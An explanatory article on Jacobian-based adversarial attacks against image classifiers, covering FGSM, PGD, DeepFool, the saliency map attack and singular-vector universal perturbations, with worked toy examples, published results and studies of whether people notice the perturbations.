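# Jacobian-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers: how they work, whether they transfer, and what defends against them

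## How small changes to an image mislead a classifier

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that labels what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would still name the object correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label they had chosen. In their best-known figure, AlexNet labels every altered photograph "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

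Their search minimised the length of the change while requiring the classifier to output the chosen label and every pixel to stay within its legal range. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the change's length and the network's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the chosen label. They then adjusted the weight.

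Random noise does much less damage than changes chosen to mislead the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The digits became hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes found by search, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and an attacker can find the damaging directions using a table of derivatives called the Jacobian.

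### From pixels to a ranked list

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Networks usually take these values divided by 255, so a change of 1 in the file changes the network's input by 1/255.

The network uses these numbers to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and so on down the list. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an attacker has to change the differences between logits.

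Imagine a classifier with three classes, and an image with only four values.

| Class | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Current logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Dog | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Fox | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The twelve numbers in the middle are the Jacobian, J. Each is the derivative of a logit with respect to an image value. The −1 at the start of the dog row means raising value 1 by a small amount lowers the dog logit by about the same amount. A classifier for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, has a Jacobian with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and the entries differ from image to image.

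Close to the image x, the Jacobian predicts what a change δ will do to the vector of logits z:

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Jδ

This is called linearisation because it replaces the network near one image with a linear approximation. For δ = (−0.05, 0.05, 0.05, −0.05), the cat logit changes by 2 × (−0.05) − 1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.05 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.20. The same calculation gives +0.20 for dog and −0.05 for fox. The new logits are 2.80 for cat, 2.90 for dog and 0.95 for fox, so dog now ranks first.

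Subtracting the cat row from the dog row gives (−3, 3, 1, −1). Each entry of that δ is 0.05 with the sign of the matching difference, so every entry raises the dog score relative to the cat score.

### Why many small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that this lack of cancellation is the main reason adversarial examples exist. They blamed the nearly linear behavior that designers build into networks to make them easier to train, whereas earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If a score depends linearly on n values with an average absolute sensitivity of m, and an attacker moves each value by ε in its best direction, the score shifts by ε × m × n. The shift grows with n even though no single value changes by more than ε.

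Suppose the 150,528 values of a photograph have a mean absolute sensitivity of 0.001 for some logit, and the attacker moves each by 8/255, about 3% of the range. One value alone shifts the logit by 0.00003. All of them together shift it by

150,528 × 8/255 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7

Because softmax exponentiates logits, that increase multiplies the class's odds against a class with an unchanged logit by more than a hundred. If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each change by coin toss, their effects nearly cancel. When all the sensitivities have the same magnitude, the typical shift is 8/255 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.012, which is almost 400 times smaller even though the individual changes are the same size.

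If this explanation is right, larger images should be easier to attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports relevant results, though the study had a different aim. Redgrave and Czajka ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on undefended classifiers and let it change each pixel value by at most 1/255, one step in an 8-bit image file. Accuracy fell from 92% to 39% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32 by 32 pixel images, and from 74% to 0.15% on 224 by 224 pixel photographs of birds.

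The difference is in the expected direction, but the datasets differ in more than the number of pixels. The bird dataset has 200 species, many of them alike, so its classes probably lie closer together. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into 100 classes, and accuracy on them under the same attack was 14%. Some of the gap must therefore come from the classes rather than the number of pixels.

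### The shortest way across a boundary

"Small" needs a definition before anyone can look for the smallest change, and attackers use four. The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. In the toy example cat leads dog by 0.3, and each of these changes closes that gap exactly:

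| Change δ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| (−0.045, 0.045, 0.015, −0.015) | 4 | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| (−0.0375, 0.0375, 0.0375, −0.0375) | 4 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.0375 |

An attacker who counts pixels would pick the top row, and one who cares about the largest change would pick the bottom row. The middle row is the shortest in the ℓ2 sense, and its derivation takes three lines. Write w for the dog row minus the cat row and g for the gap of 0.3. The change must satisfy w·δ = g. For a δ of given length, the product w·δ is largest when δ points along w, so the shortest solution is

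δ = g w / ‖w‖², with length g / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖² is 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20, so δ is 0.015 times w and its length is 0.067. By the same formula, the distance to the boundary between cat and fox is 0.67, ten times as far.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this to real networks by repeating it. For each rival class, the algorithm subtracts the current label's Jacobian row from the rival's row and divides the gap in logits by the length of that difference. The smallest result identifies the nearest boundary, and the algorithm moves the image toward it using the formula above. Because a real network's boundaries are curved, the image may not have crossed yet, so the algorithm computes new rows at the new point and steps again until the label changes. The iterations tend to stop right on the boundary, so the algorithm then multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to push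 the image over.

The method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change. It also extends to other norms. In the ℓ∞ version, each step moves every value by the same amount, which is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute entries of w. This gives the bottom row of the table (0.3 / 8 = 0.0375).

### Following the gradient of a loss

DeepFool needs one Jacobian row for each rival class it considers. Computing each row takes one backward pass through the network, the procedure that also computes derivatives during training. An attack that differentiates only the loss, which is a single number, needs just one backward pass.

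The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced alongside their linear explanation of adversarial examples, changes the image in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image values, takes the sign of each entry, and adds ε times that sign to the image. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, this step increases the linearised loss as much as possible, because each value contributes to the loss independently and can change by the full ε.

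The step is optimal for a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 on such a model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks the step is an approximation, and a rough one when the step is large. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that on ImageNet the error stayed between 63% and 69% for values of ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

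*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) offers a reason for that. Many networks divide image space into small regions and are exactly linear within each one. The paper counts the regions that a straight line crosses as it leaves an image, and lines in the FGSM direction typically crossed more than lines in random directions. An image and its adversarial version therefore lie in different regions, which contradicts the strict form of the linear explanation. This matters less for the attack itself, which needs a direction that misleads the classifier but not an accurate prediction of the logits.

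Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles the curvature by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient before each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point within ε of the original image. After each small signed step, they move any pixel value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, with ε set to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Testing this network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

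They also conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images, and the runs for each image ended at very similar losses. This is good evidence about those images, but it doesn't prove the conjecture.

In a comparison by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, DeepFool appeared to need much smaller perturbations than FGSM. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, against 4.7% for FGSM. But they used a single ε for FGSM across the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images, so most images were perturbed more than necessary. They also measured perturbation size by ℓ2 norm, which FGSM doesn't try to minimise.

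#### What a gradient has to do with the Jacobian

Every gradient in these attacks is already a mixture of Jacobian rows. The loss depends on the image only through the logits, so by the chain rule

gradient of L = Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ) × (row k of J)

For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the weight on each wrong class is its probability, and the weight on the true class is its probability minus 1. These weights add up to zero, so the gradient is a weighted sum of row differences, each a wrong class's row minus the true class's row. DeepFool uses the same differences. In the toy example, the probabilities are about 0.53, 0.39 and 0.07, and the gradient is (−1.33, 1.33, 0.32, −0.39), which is mostly the dog-minus-cat difference plus a small amount of the fox-minus-cat difference.

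Taking signs removes this property. The signs of that gradient are (−1, 1, 1, −1), and no mixture of the three rows produces them. Matching the first, third and fourth entries requires weights of −1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, which make the second entry 1/3 instead of 1. In a real classifier, the 1,000 rows span at most 1,000 of 150,528 dimensions, so a pattern of signs will almost certainly fall outside their span. An unsigned step, scaled to a fixed ℓ2 length, stays inside it. After several unsigned steps, the total is still a mixture of rows, but the rows come from several Jacobians, one for each point along the way. The literature sometimes blurs the difference between signed and unsigned steps. For example, the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely used attack toolkit, omits the sign from its formula for FGSM.

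A plain gradient attack uses a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, with weights set by the loss. Computing the whole Jacobian therefore doesn't in itself give an attack new information, but it lets the attacker choose the weights, for example to put several classes in a particular order, or look for singular vectors, the directions to which the outputs as a group respond most. On ImageNet, this takes up to 1,000 backward passes, compared with one for a gradient.

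### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

All these methods assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the network's weights and can differentiate through it. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may be every logit, a few probabilities or just a label. An attacker who sees every logit could still measure the Jacobian by changing one input value slightly at a time, but this takes 150,528 queries for a single photograph, plus one for the original image.

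An attacker who doesn't have the target model can also compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they do have, and hope that it transfers to the target. This usually makes the attack weaker. Mądry and colleagues' hardened network kept 64.2% accuracy against seven-step PGD images computed on an independently trained copy, and 50.0% against images computed on its own weights.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label chosen in advance, as with the ostriches. DeepFool as published is untargeted, since it moves the image toward the nearest decision boundary. FGSM and PGD can be untargeted, raising the loss for the true label, or targeted, lowering the loss for the chosen one. An ordered top-K attack must put K chosen classes in the first K places in a chosen order, so each chosen logit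 has to exceed the next one and the last of them has to exceed all the remaining logits.

Success rates for these goals aren't comparable. ImageNet contains over a hundred dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed just by changing the predicted label from one terrier breed to another.

### Whether people notice a change of 8/255

Papers on adversarial attacks often treat a perturbation as invisible if no pixel value changes by more than 8/255 of its range. Mądry and colleagues used this limit for the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10, and said that finding better measures of perceptual similarity was important future work. A shared limit lets researchers compare attacks and defences, but it doesn't establish that people can't see the changes, and the evidence on that is mixed.

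Redgrave and Czajka gave 330 people examples of clean and perturbed images to learn from, then showed them bird photographs. The participants spotted over 80% of the images perturbed at 8/255 but almost always missed changes of 1/255, so they weren't simply calling every image perturbed. Changes of 1/255 were enough to reduce the undefended bird classifier's accuracy to 0.15%, so the visibility of 8/255 changes matters mainly for attacks on hardened classifiers, which require larger changes.

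Viewers in other studies were worse at spotting perturbations. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that process both images and text, participants who knew to look for perturbations flagged 27.4% of images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports 60.8% correct judgements on photographs of faces at 8/255 and 88% at 16/255.

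Part of the disagreement comes from the attacks themselves. In a second experiment in *Pushing the Frontier*, ten people looked at images from four attacks, all with the same limit of 16/255, and picked out those that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from the most conspicuous attack and about 30% of those from the two least conspicuous. Ten people is a small sample, but that doesn't explain so wide a spread. The limit caps how much each value can change but doesn't restrict how the changes are arranged.

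In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had participants increase a perturbation in increments until the picture looked just noticeably different, and analysed results from the 42 people who passed attention checks. For an FGSM perturbation of a panda, the median total change at that point was 1,068,581 steps over 268,203 values, or about 4 steps per value, which is half the usual limit. However, the participants could flip back to the original, which someone inspecting a suspicious image usually can't do.

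On a photograph of a cat, people noticed changes to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37 steps, but needed 62 when the same number of values were scattered at random. Any of the norms above would give both changes the same threshold, so none of them can match what people see. Norms can also overstate how visible a change is. Rotating a picture slightly is almost imperceptible yet produces a large distance in every norm, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out.

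As a result, authors differ on which perturbations they call imperceptible. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers that read marks on ballots, calls perturbations of up to 8/255 imperceptible, based on a figure with sample images. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated pictures, measured the distortion of its own images at the same limit but does not call the perturbations imperceptible.

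In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether perturbations sway people's judgments, rather than whether people notice them. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had unlimited time to decide which looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2 file steps, they chose the version favoured by the networks used to make the perturbations 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. A separate network, not used to make the perturbations, chose the favoured version 85.3% of the time.

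When people only had to name what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16/255. The experiments therefore support the claim that at 8/255 a person will still recognize an omelette, though they may notice that someone has altered the image.

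## The saliency map attack on handwritten digits

FGSM and PGD change almost every pixel of an image slightly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which instead tries to change as few pixels as possible (keeping the ℓ0 norm of the perturbation small), each by the largest possible amount. It was the first attack named after the Jacobian. It is targeted and needs the network's weights.

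A saliency map scores every pixel by its influence on a classifier's output. Researchers were already using such maps to visualise what a network responds to when Papernot and colleagues adapted them to show an attacker which pixels to change.

### Scoring the pixels

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to report a target class t. For each pixel i, the Jacobian supplies two numbers. The first, aᵢ, is the derivative of the target's logit with respect to that pixel. The other, bᵢ, is the sum of the derivatives of all the other logits. The pixel's score is

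S(i) = aᵢ × |bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, and S(i) = 0 otherwise

The two sign conditions rule out any pixel that, when brightened, would lower the target's logit or raise the sum of the other logits. A second version of the map reverses both signs to find pixels to darken.

This example uses the toy classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox. Its four image values represent four grey pixels, and the target class is dog.

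| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog derivative (a) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat plus fox derivatives (b) | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only pixel 3 has a positive score, so the attack brightens it. This is a poor choice because dog trails cat by 0.3, and closing that gap takes a rise of 0.3 in pixel 3 but only 0.1 in pixel 2. Pixel 2 scores zero because brightening it raises the fox logit as much as it lowers the cat logit, and the formula weights both changes equally, even though fox is too far behind to matter.

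On real images very few pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs of pixels. They summed the two pixels' a values and b values before checking the signs, so one pixel could make up for a flaw in the other. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and the other has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails alone, but their sums are a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which give a score of 26.55. In the toy example, the best pair is pixels 2 and 3, so the pair search finds the pixel that the single-pixel search missed.

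In each round, the attack computes the Jacobian at the current image, sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness and removes them from the search. It stops when the classifier outputs the target class, when no pixels are left to search, or when it reaches a limit on the number of altered pixels. In the main experiment, this limit was 14.5% of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image, which allows 56 rounds of two pixels each, or 112 pixels.

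### How often it worked

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for reading digits, with 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test images. They first took one image of each digit and tried to turn it into each of the other nine, with no limit on altered pixels. All 90 attempts succeeded. They then attacked 30,000 images with nine targets each, or 270,000 attempts, under the 14.5% limit. Of these, 97.10% succeeded, changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels (32 out of 784) and taking less than a second each. Darkening pixels succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

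The hardest targets were 1 and 7, and the easiest were 0, 8 and 9. The hardest digits to start from were 0, 2 and 8. This fits an attack that can only add white pixels, since a few extra strokes turn a 1 into something like an 8, but adding white can't erase the loops of an 8. Papernot and colleagues followed the class probabilities during the attack and found that the difficult pairs needed more changes to leave the original class. After that, reaching the target took about the same effort for every pair.

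They also ran the attack on an all-black image. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the white pixels it added formed a digit that a person could clearly recognise, so at least some of the influential pixels lie where the strokes of the target digit would be.

The 97% figure depends on the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran the original attack on a better-trained LeNet-5 with 99.49% test accuracy, and it succeeded in only 87.3% of attempts. On a second LeNet-5 with 98.94% accuracy, it succeeded in 96.7%, close to the original result.

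### Few changed pixels can still be easy to see

Papernot and colleagues showed original and altered images to 349 people online and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. People correctly identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels altered (112 of 784), and 71% of those with more pixels altered.

The questions tested whether people could read the digits, so the answers don't support the paper's conclusion that people cannot perceive the perturbation. Someone can read a 3 covered in white specks and still see the specks. The ℓ0 norm does not measure how much each pixel changes, and a black pixel that turns white here changes by the full 255 steps. That is about four times the change at which people in the experiment by Sen and colleagues typically noticed scattered values.

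Software can also detect the specks. Papernot and colleagues found that neighbouring pixels always differed more in their altered digits than in the originals, though they warned that comparing neighbouring pixels might not expose altered images in other settings. *USAD* (2026) presents a statistical detector of adversarial images that reached the maximum detection power of 1.000 in nearly all tests on sparse perturbations, which altered 10 to 100 pixels.

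An attacker can make each change fainter by changing more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, compared changing each pixel fully with changing it in steps of 0.1, up to a limit of 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, the smaller steps raised the average number of pixels changed from 14.9 to 31.5 but reduced the Euclidean length of the perturbation from 3.04 to 1.71. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lets the attacker adjust this trade-off by controlling which pixels or groups of pixels change and how much each pixel changes.

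### The cost of searching pairs

Papernot and colleagues saw no reason to expect worse results on larger networks. Larger images are the main difficulty, because the attack searches all pairs of input values in every round, and n values form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A digit image has 306,936 pairs, and a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 colour values, has 4.7 million. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, which have 268,203 values and about 36 billion pairs. Storing a four-byte score for each of those pairs would take about 144 gigabytes.

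The derivatives require little computation by comparison. The sum bᵢ equals the derivative of the total of all logits, minus aᵢ, so two backward passes are enough, even with 1,000 classes.

Part of the count comes from treating a pixel's red, green and blue values as separate items. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, counted whole pixels instead, because they did not consider it meaningful to restrict an attacker to one colour of a pixel. Counting whole pixels would still leave about 4 billion pairs for Inception.

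Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ0 attack avoids the pair search by ruling pixels out instead of adding them. It starts with a perturbation that may change every pixel, finds the pixels whose changes contribute least, excludes those from further change, and repeats with the rest. Carlini and Wagner describe it as the first published attack to cause targeted misclassification on ImageNet. However, it is slow. Combey and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half on a graphics processor to get a single CIFAR-10 image misclassified as each of the nine other classes.

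### Better scores from the same Jacobian

Combey and colleagues kept the pair search but changed the score. Their weighted saliency map multiplies the derivative of each rival class by that class's current probability, so unlikely classes have little effect on the score. In the toy example, cat has a probability of 0.53 and fox 0.07. Pixel 2 now has b = −0.53 + 0.07 = −0.46 and a score of 0.92, while pixel 3 scores only 0.07, so the attack correctly chooses pixel 2.

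Their Taylor map also accounts for how much brighter a pixel can get, by multiplying both a and b by the distance to full brightness. If pixel 2 were already at 0.9 and pixel 3 at 0.1, the scores would be 0.009 and 0.058, and the attack would choose pixel 3. That is again the better choice, because raising pixel 2 to full brightness would add only 0.3 to the cat logit, while doing the same to pixel 3 would add 0.9.

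Combey and colleagues compared the three scores on test images, with the same maximum number of rounds on both datasets:

| Score | MNIST success | MNIST pixels changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack did even better on CIFAR-10, with 99.9% success and 25.0 values changed, but it was so slow that Combey and colleagues ran it on only 100 images. It took an hour and a half to do what the new maps did in 100 seconds.

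With Wiyatno and Xu's maximal attack, the attacker no longer has to choose a target class or decide whether to brighten or darken pixels. In each round, the attack scores every pair of pixels for every class and in both directions, then applies the best change. It stops at any wrong label, so its average of 14.9 pixels on MNIST isn't comparable with the 32 that Papernot and colleagues reported for targets chosen in advance. In one fairer test, which let the original attack use the easiest target for each image, the maximal attack changed fewer pixels on MNIST (14.1 against 17.9) but more values on CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5), so choosing the best pair in each round evidently doesn't guarantee the fewest changes overall.

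Papernot and colleagues used derivatives of the logits because softmax makes the derivatives of the probabilities extreme. But in the same test, Wiyatno and Xu found that the original attack needed to change 17.9 pixels per digit with probabilities, compared with 52.0 with logits. Probabilities probably worked better because the derivative of the target class's probability already weights each rival class by its own probability, a correction that Combey and colleagues later added to the logit version. Logits were still necessary against defensive distillation, which makes the derivatives of the probabilities almost vanish.

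### Sparse attacks in 2025 and 2026

All of these scores use the Jacobian to predict what happens when a pixel moves across much or all of its range, but linearisation is only accurate for small changes to the current image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares the predicted and actual changes in the margin, which is the true class's lead over its closest rival, when one pixel is changed. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine hardened CIFAR-10 networks. On five ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04, which makes the predicted sizes practically useless.

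The signs of the derivatives are more informative. Setting each of a pixel's three colour channels to its minimum or maximum gives eight extreme colours. On the hardened CIFAR-10 networks, the colour indicated by the signs was the most damaging of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random guess.

This explains why current attacks check their steps. Sparse-RS uses no derivatives. It swaps some of the altered pixels for random others, gives those random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if the classifier does worse. GRS, the new attack in *Propose with the Gradient*, uses derivatives to suggest swaps but applies the same test before keeping them. Sparse-PGD, which adapts PGD to a fixed number of pixels, follows the gradient and accepts every step. σ-zero, published in 2025, minimises a smooth approximation of the ℓ0 norm. The comparison doesn't include the original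 saliency map attack, but it does include GreedyPixel, a similar method that sets pixels one at a time in an order fixed by their saliency in the unaltered image.

The table shows accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the better of two versions.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | ImageNet, 50 pixels | CIFAR-10 network hardened against sparse attacks, 20 pixels |
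|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 36.8% | 42.2% | 83.3% |
| σ-zero | 3.2% | 5.7% | 85.8% |
| Sparse-PGD | 0.2% | 3.7% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 0.1% | 5.3% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 0.1% | 3.3% | 58.0% |

Fifty pixels are about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 photograph, far less than the 4% of a digit image that the saliency map attack changed. The tasks differ, though, because any wrong label counts as success here, rather than only a chosen one. The comparison of attacks also favours those built for a fixed number of pixels, which σ-zero is not, and it comes from the developers of GRS. They ran most of the rival attacks using each attack's official code, and they reported one CIFAR-10 network on which GRS was clearly weaker than Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS combined. GRS reduced that network's accuracy to 6.4%, while the other two together reduced it to 4.7%.

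A test on GRS shows the benefit of checking each step. When its developers made it accept every swap, between 9 and 29 percentage points more of the images survived the attack. The choice of attack also matters when testing a defence. The hardened network in the last column was trained with Sparse-PGD and kept 80.5% accuracy under that attack, but random swaps that ignored the gradient reduced its accuracy to 61.4%.

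## Perturbations from singular vectors that work on many images

FGSM, DeepFool and the saliency map attack all fit a perturbation to one image, so an attacker has to repeat the computation for each new image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the label of most images when added to them. The attacker can compute it once and add it to every frame of a video, for example to hide pedestrians from a detector. One way to build such a pattern is to find the direction in image space to which a network responds most strongly over a few dozen images. The singular value decomposition ranks directions by this kind of response.

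### The direction that moves the outputs most

Here is a Jacobian, A, for a toy network with three input values and two outputs.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Output 2 | 2 | 3 | −2 |

Raising value 1 by 1 moves the outputs by (3, 2), a distance of 3.61. Raising value 3 by 1 moves them by (2, −2), a distance of 2.83. The singular value decomposition finds the best direction of all and ranks the rest. For this matrix it gives three input directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others:

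| Right singular vector | Movement of the outputs | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| (0.707, 0.707, 0) | (3.54, 3.54) | 5 |
| (0.236, −0.236, 0.943) | (2.12, −2.12) | 3 |
| (0.667, −0.667, −0.333) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Each singular value is the distance the outputs move when the input moves one unit along the matching singular vector. Here the singular values are 5, 3 and 0. Any change to the input is a sum of *a* unit steps along the first vector, *b* along the second and *c* along the third. The input vectors are at right angles to each other, and so are the two nonzero output movements, so the outputs move by √(25*a*² + 9*b*²). If the change has length 1, then *a*² + *b*² + *c*² = 1, and the outputs move farthest, by 5, when the change lies entirely along the first vector.

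An ImageNet classifier's Jacobian has 150,528 columns but only 1,000 rows, so at least 149,528 of its 150,528 singular values are zero. Random noise therefore lies almost entirely along directions that, in the linear approximation, do not change the classifier's output.

### Why one direction can work on many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that different images largely share the directions to which a network is sensitive. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, because a Jacobian describes the network only near one image.

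Their algorithm goes through a set of images repeatedly. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern, and trims the result back to the size limit. They used 10,000 images and let the pattern change each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale. The resulting pattern changed the label of 78% to 94% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. This share, called the fooling rate, counts any change of label, even on images that the network had already misclassified.

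To explain the result, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the DeepFool perturbations of many images, scaled each to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. Each column points toward the nearest decision boundary. For CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, the matrix's singular values fell quickly, so a few directions account for most of the columns. The values would have fallen slowly if the boundaries around different images were oriented in unrelated directions. A random mixture of the first 100 singular vectors fooled nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random pattern of the same length.

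### Building the pattern from a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, reasoned that a change that strongly disturbs an early layer of a network will probably disturb everything after it. They therefore used the Jacobian of a hidden layer (any layer before the last), which contains the derivatives of that layer's outputs instead of those of the logits. Their method needs no labels and doesn't check whether the predicted class has changed.

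Ordinary singular vectors are computed using the Euclidean length of the input change, while universal attacks usually limit the largest change to any single value, so the best direction can differ. In the toy example, if each value may change by up to 1, the best ordinary direction scales to (1, 1, 0) and moves the outputs by (5, 5), a distance of 7.07. But (1, 1, 1) is also within the limit and moves them by (7, 3), a distance of 7.62.

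The (p,q)-singular vector covers both cases. It is the vector v that solves

maximise ‖Av‖_q subject to ‖v‖_p = 1

The p-norm measures the change to the input, and the q-norm measures the resulting change in the outputs. The q-norm raises the absolute value of each output's change to the power q, adds these up and takes the q-th root, so a large q gives most weight to the outputs that change most. Setting p = q = 2 gives the ordinary singular vector. Khrulkov and Oseledets used p = ∞ and, in their main experiments, q = 10.

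They find the vector by power iteration. With p = ∞, each round has four steps:

1. Multiply the current vector by A.
2. Raise the absolute value of each result to the power q − 1, keeping its sign.
3. Multiply by A with its rows and columns swapped.
4. Replace each entry by its sign.

With q = 2 in the toy example, (1, 0, 0) becomes (3, 2) after the first step, (13, 12, 2) after the third and (1, 1, 1) after the fourth. Another round gives (1, 1, 1) again, so the search ends. The search can also get stuck at a weak perturbation. Starting from (1, −1, 1), the third step gives (3, −3, 12). The signs of that result give the starting vector again, even though it moves the outputs by only 4.24.

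If the only row of A is the gradient of the loss for one image, the procedure returns the sign of that gradient, which is the FGSM step. Khrulkov and Oseledets point this out, but they write p = 1 where the connection requires p = ∞.

To make the pattern universal, they stack the Jacobians of a batch of images on top of one another. The stacked matrix still has one column per input value, and the iteration now maximises the sum of ‖J(x)v‖_q^q over the batch. For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, the matrix would take about 30 terabytes to store. But the iteration only needs products of the matrix with vectors, which automatic differentiation can compute without storing the matrix.

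### How many images it fooled

Khrulkov and Oseledets built each pattern from the same 64 images, scaled it so that the largest pixel change was 10 on the 0–255 scale, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. The best patterns fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. With q = 5, the rate for VGG-19 rose to about 63%.

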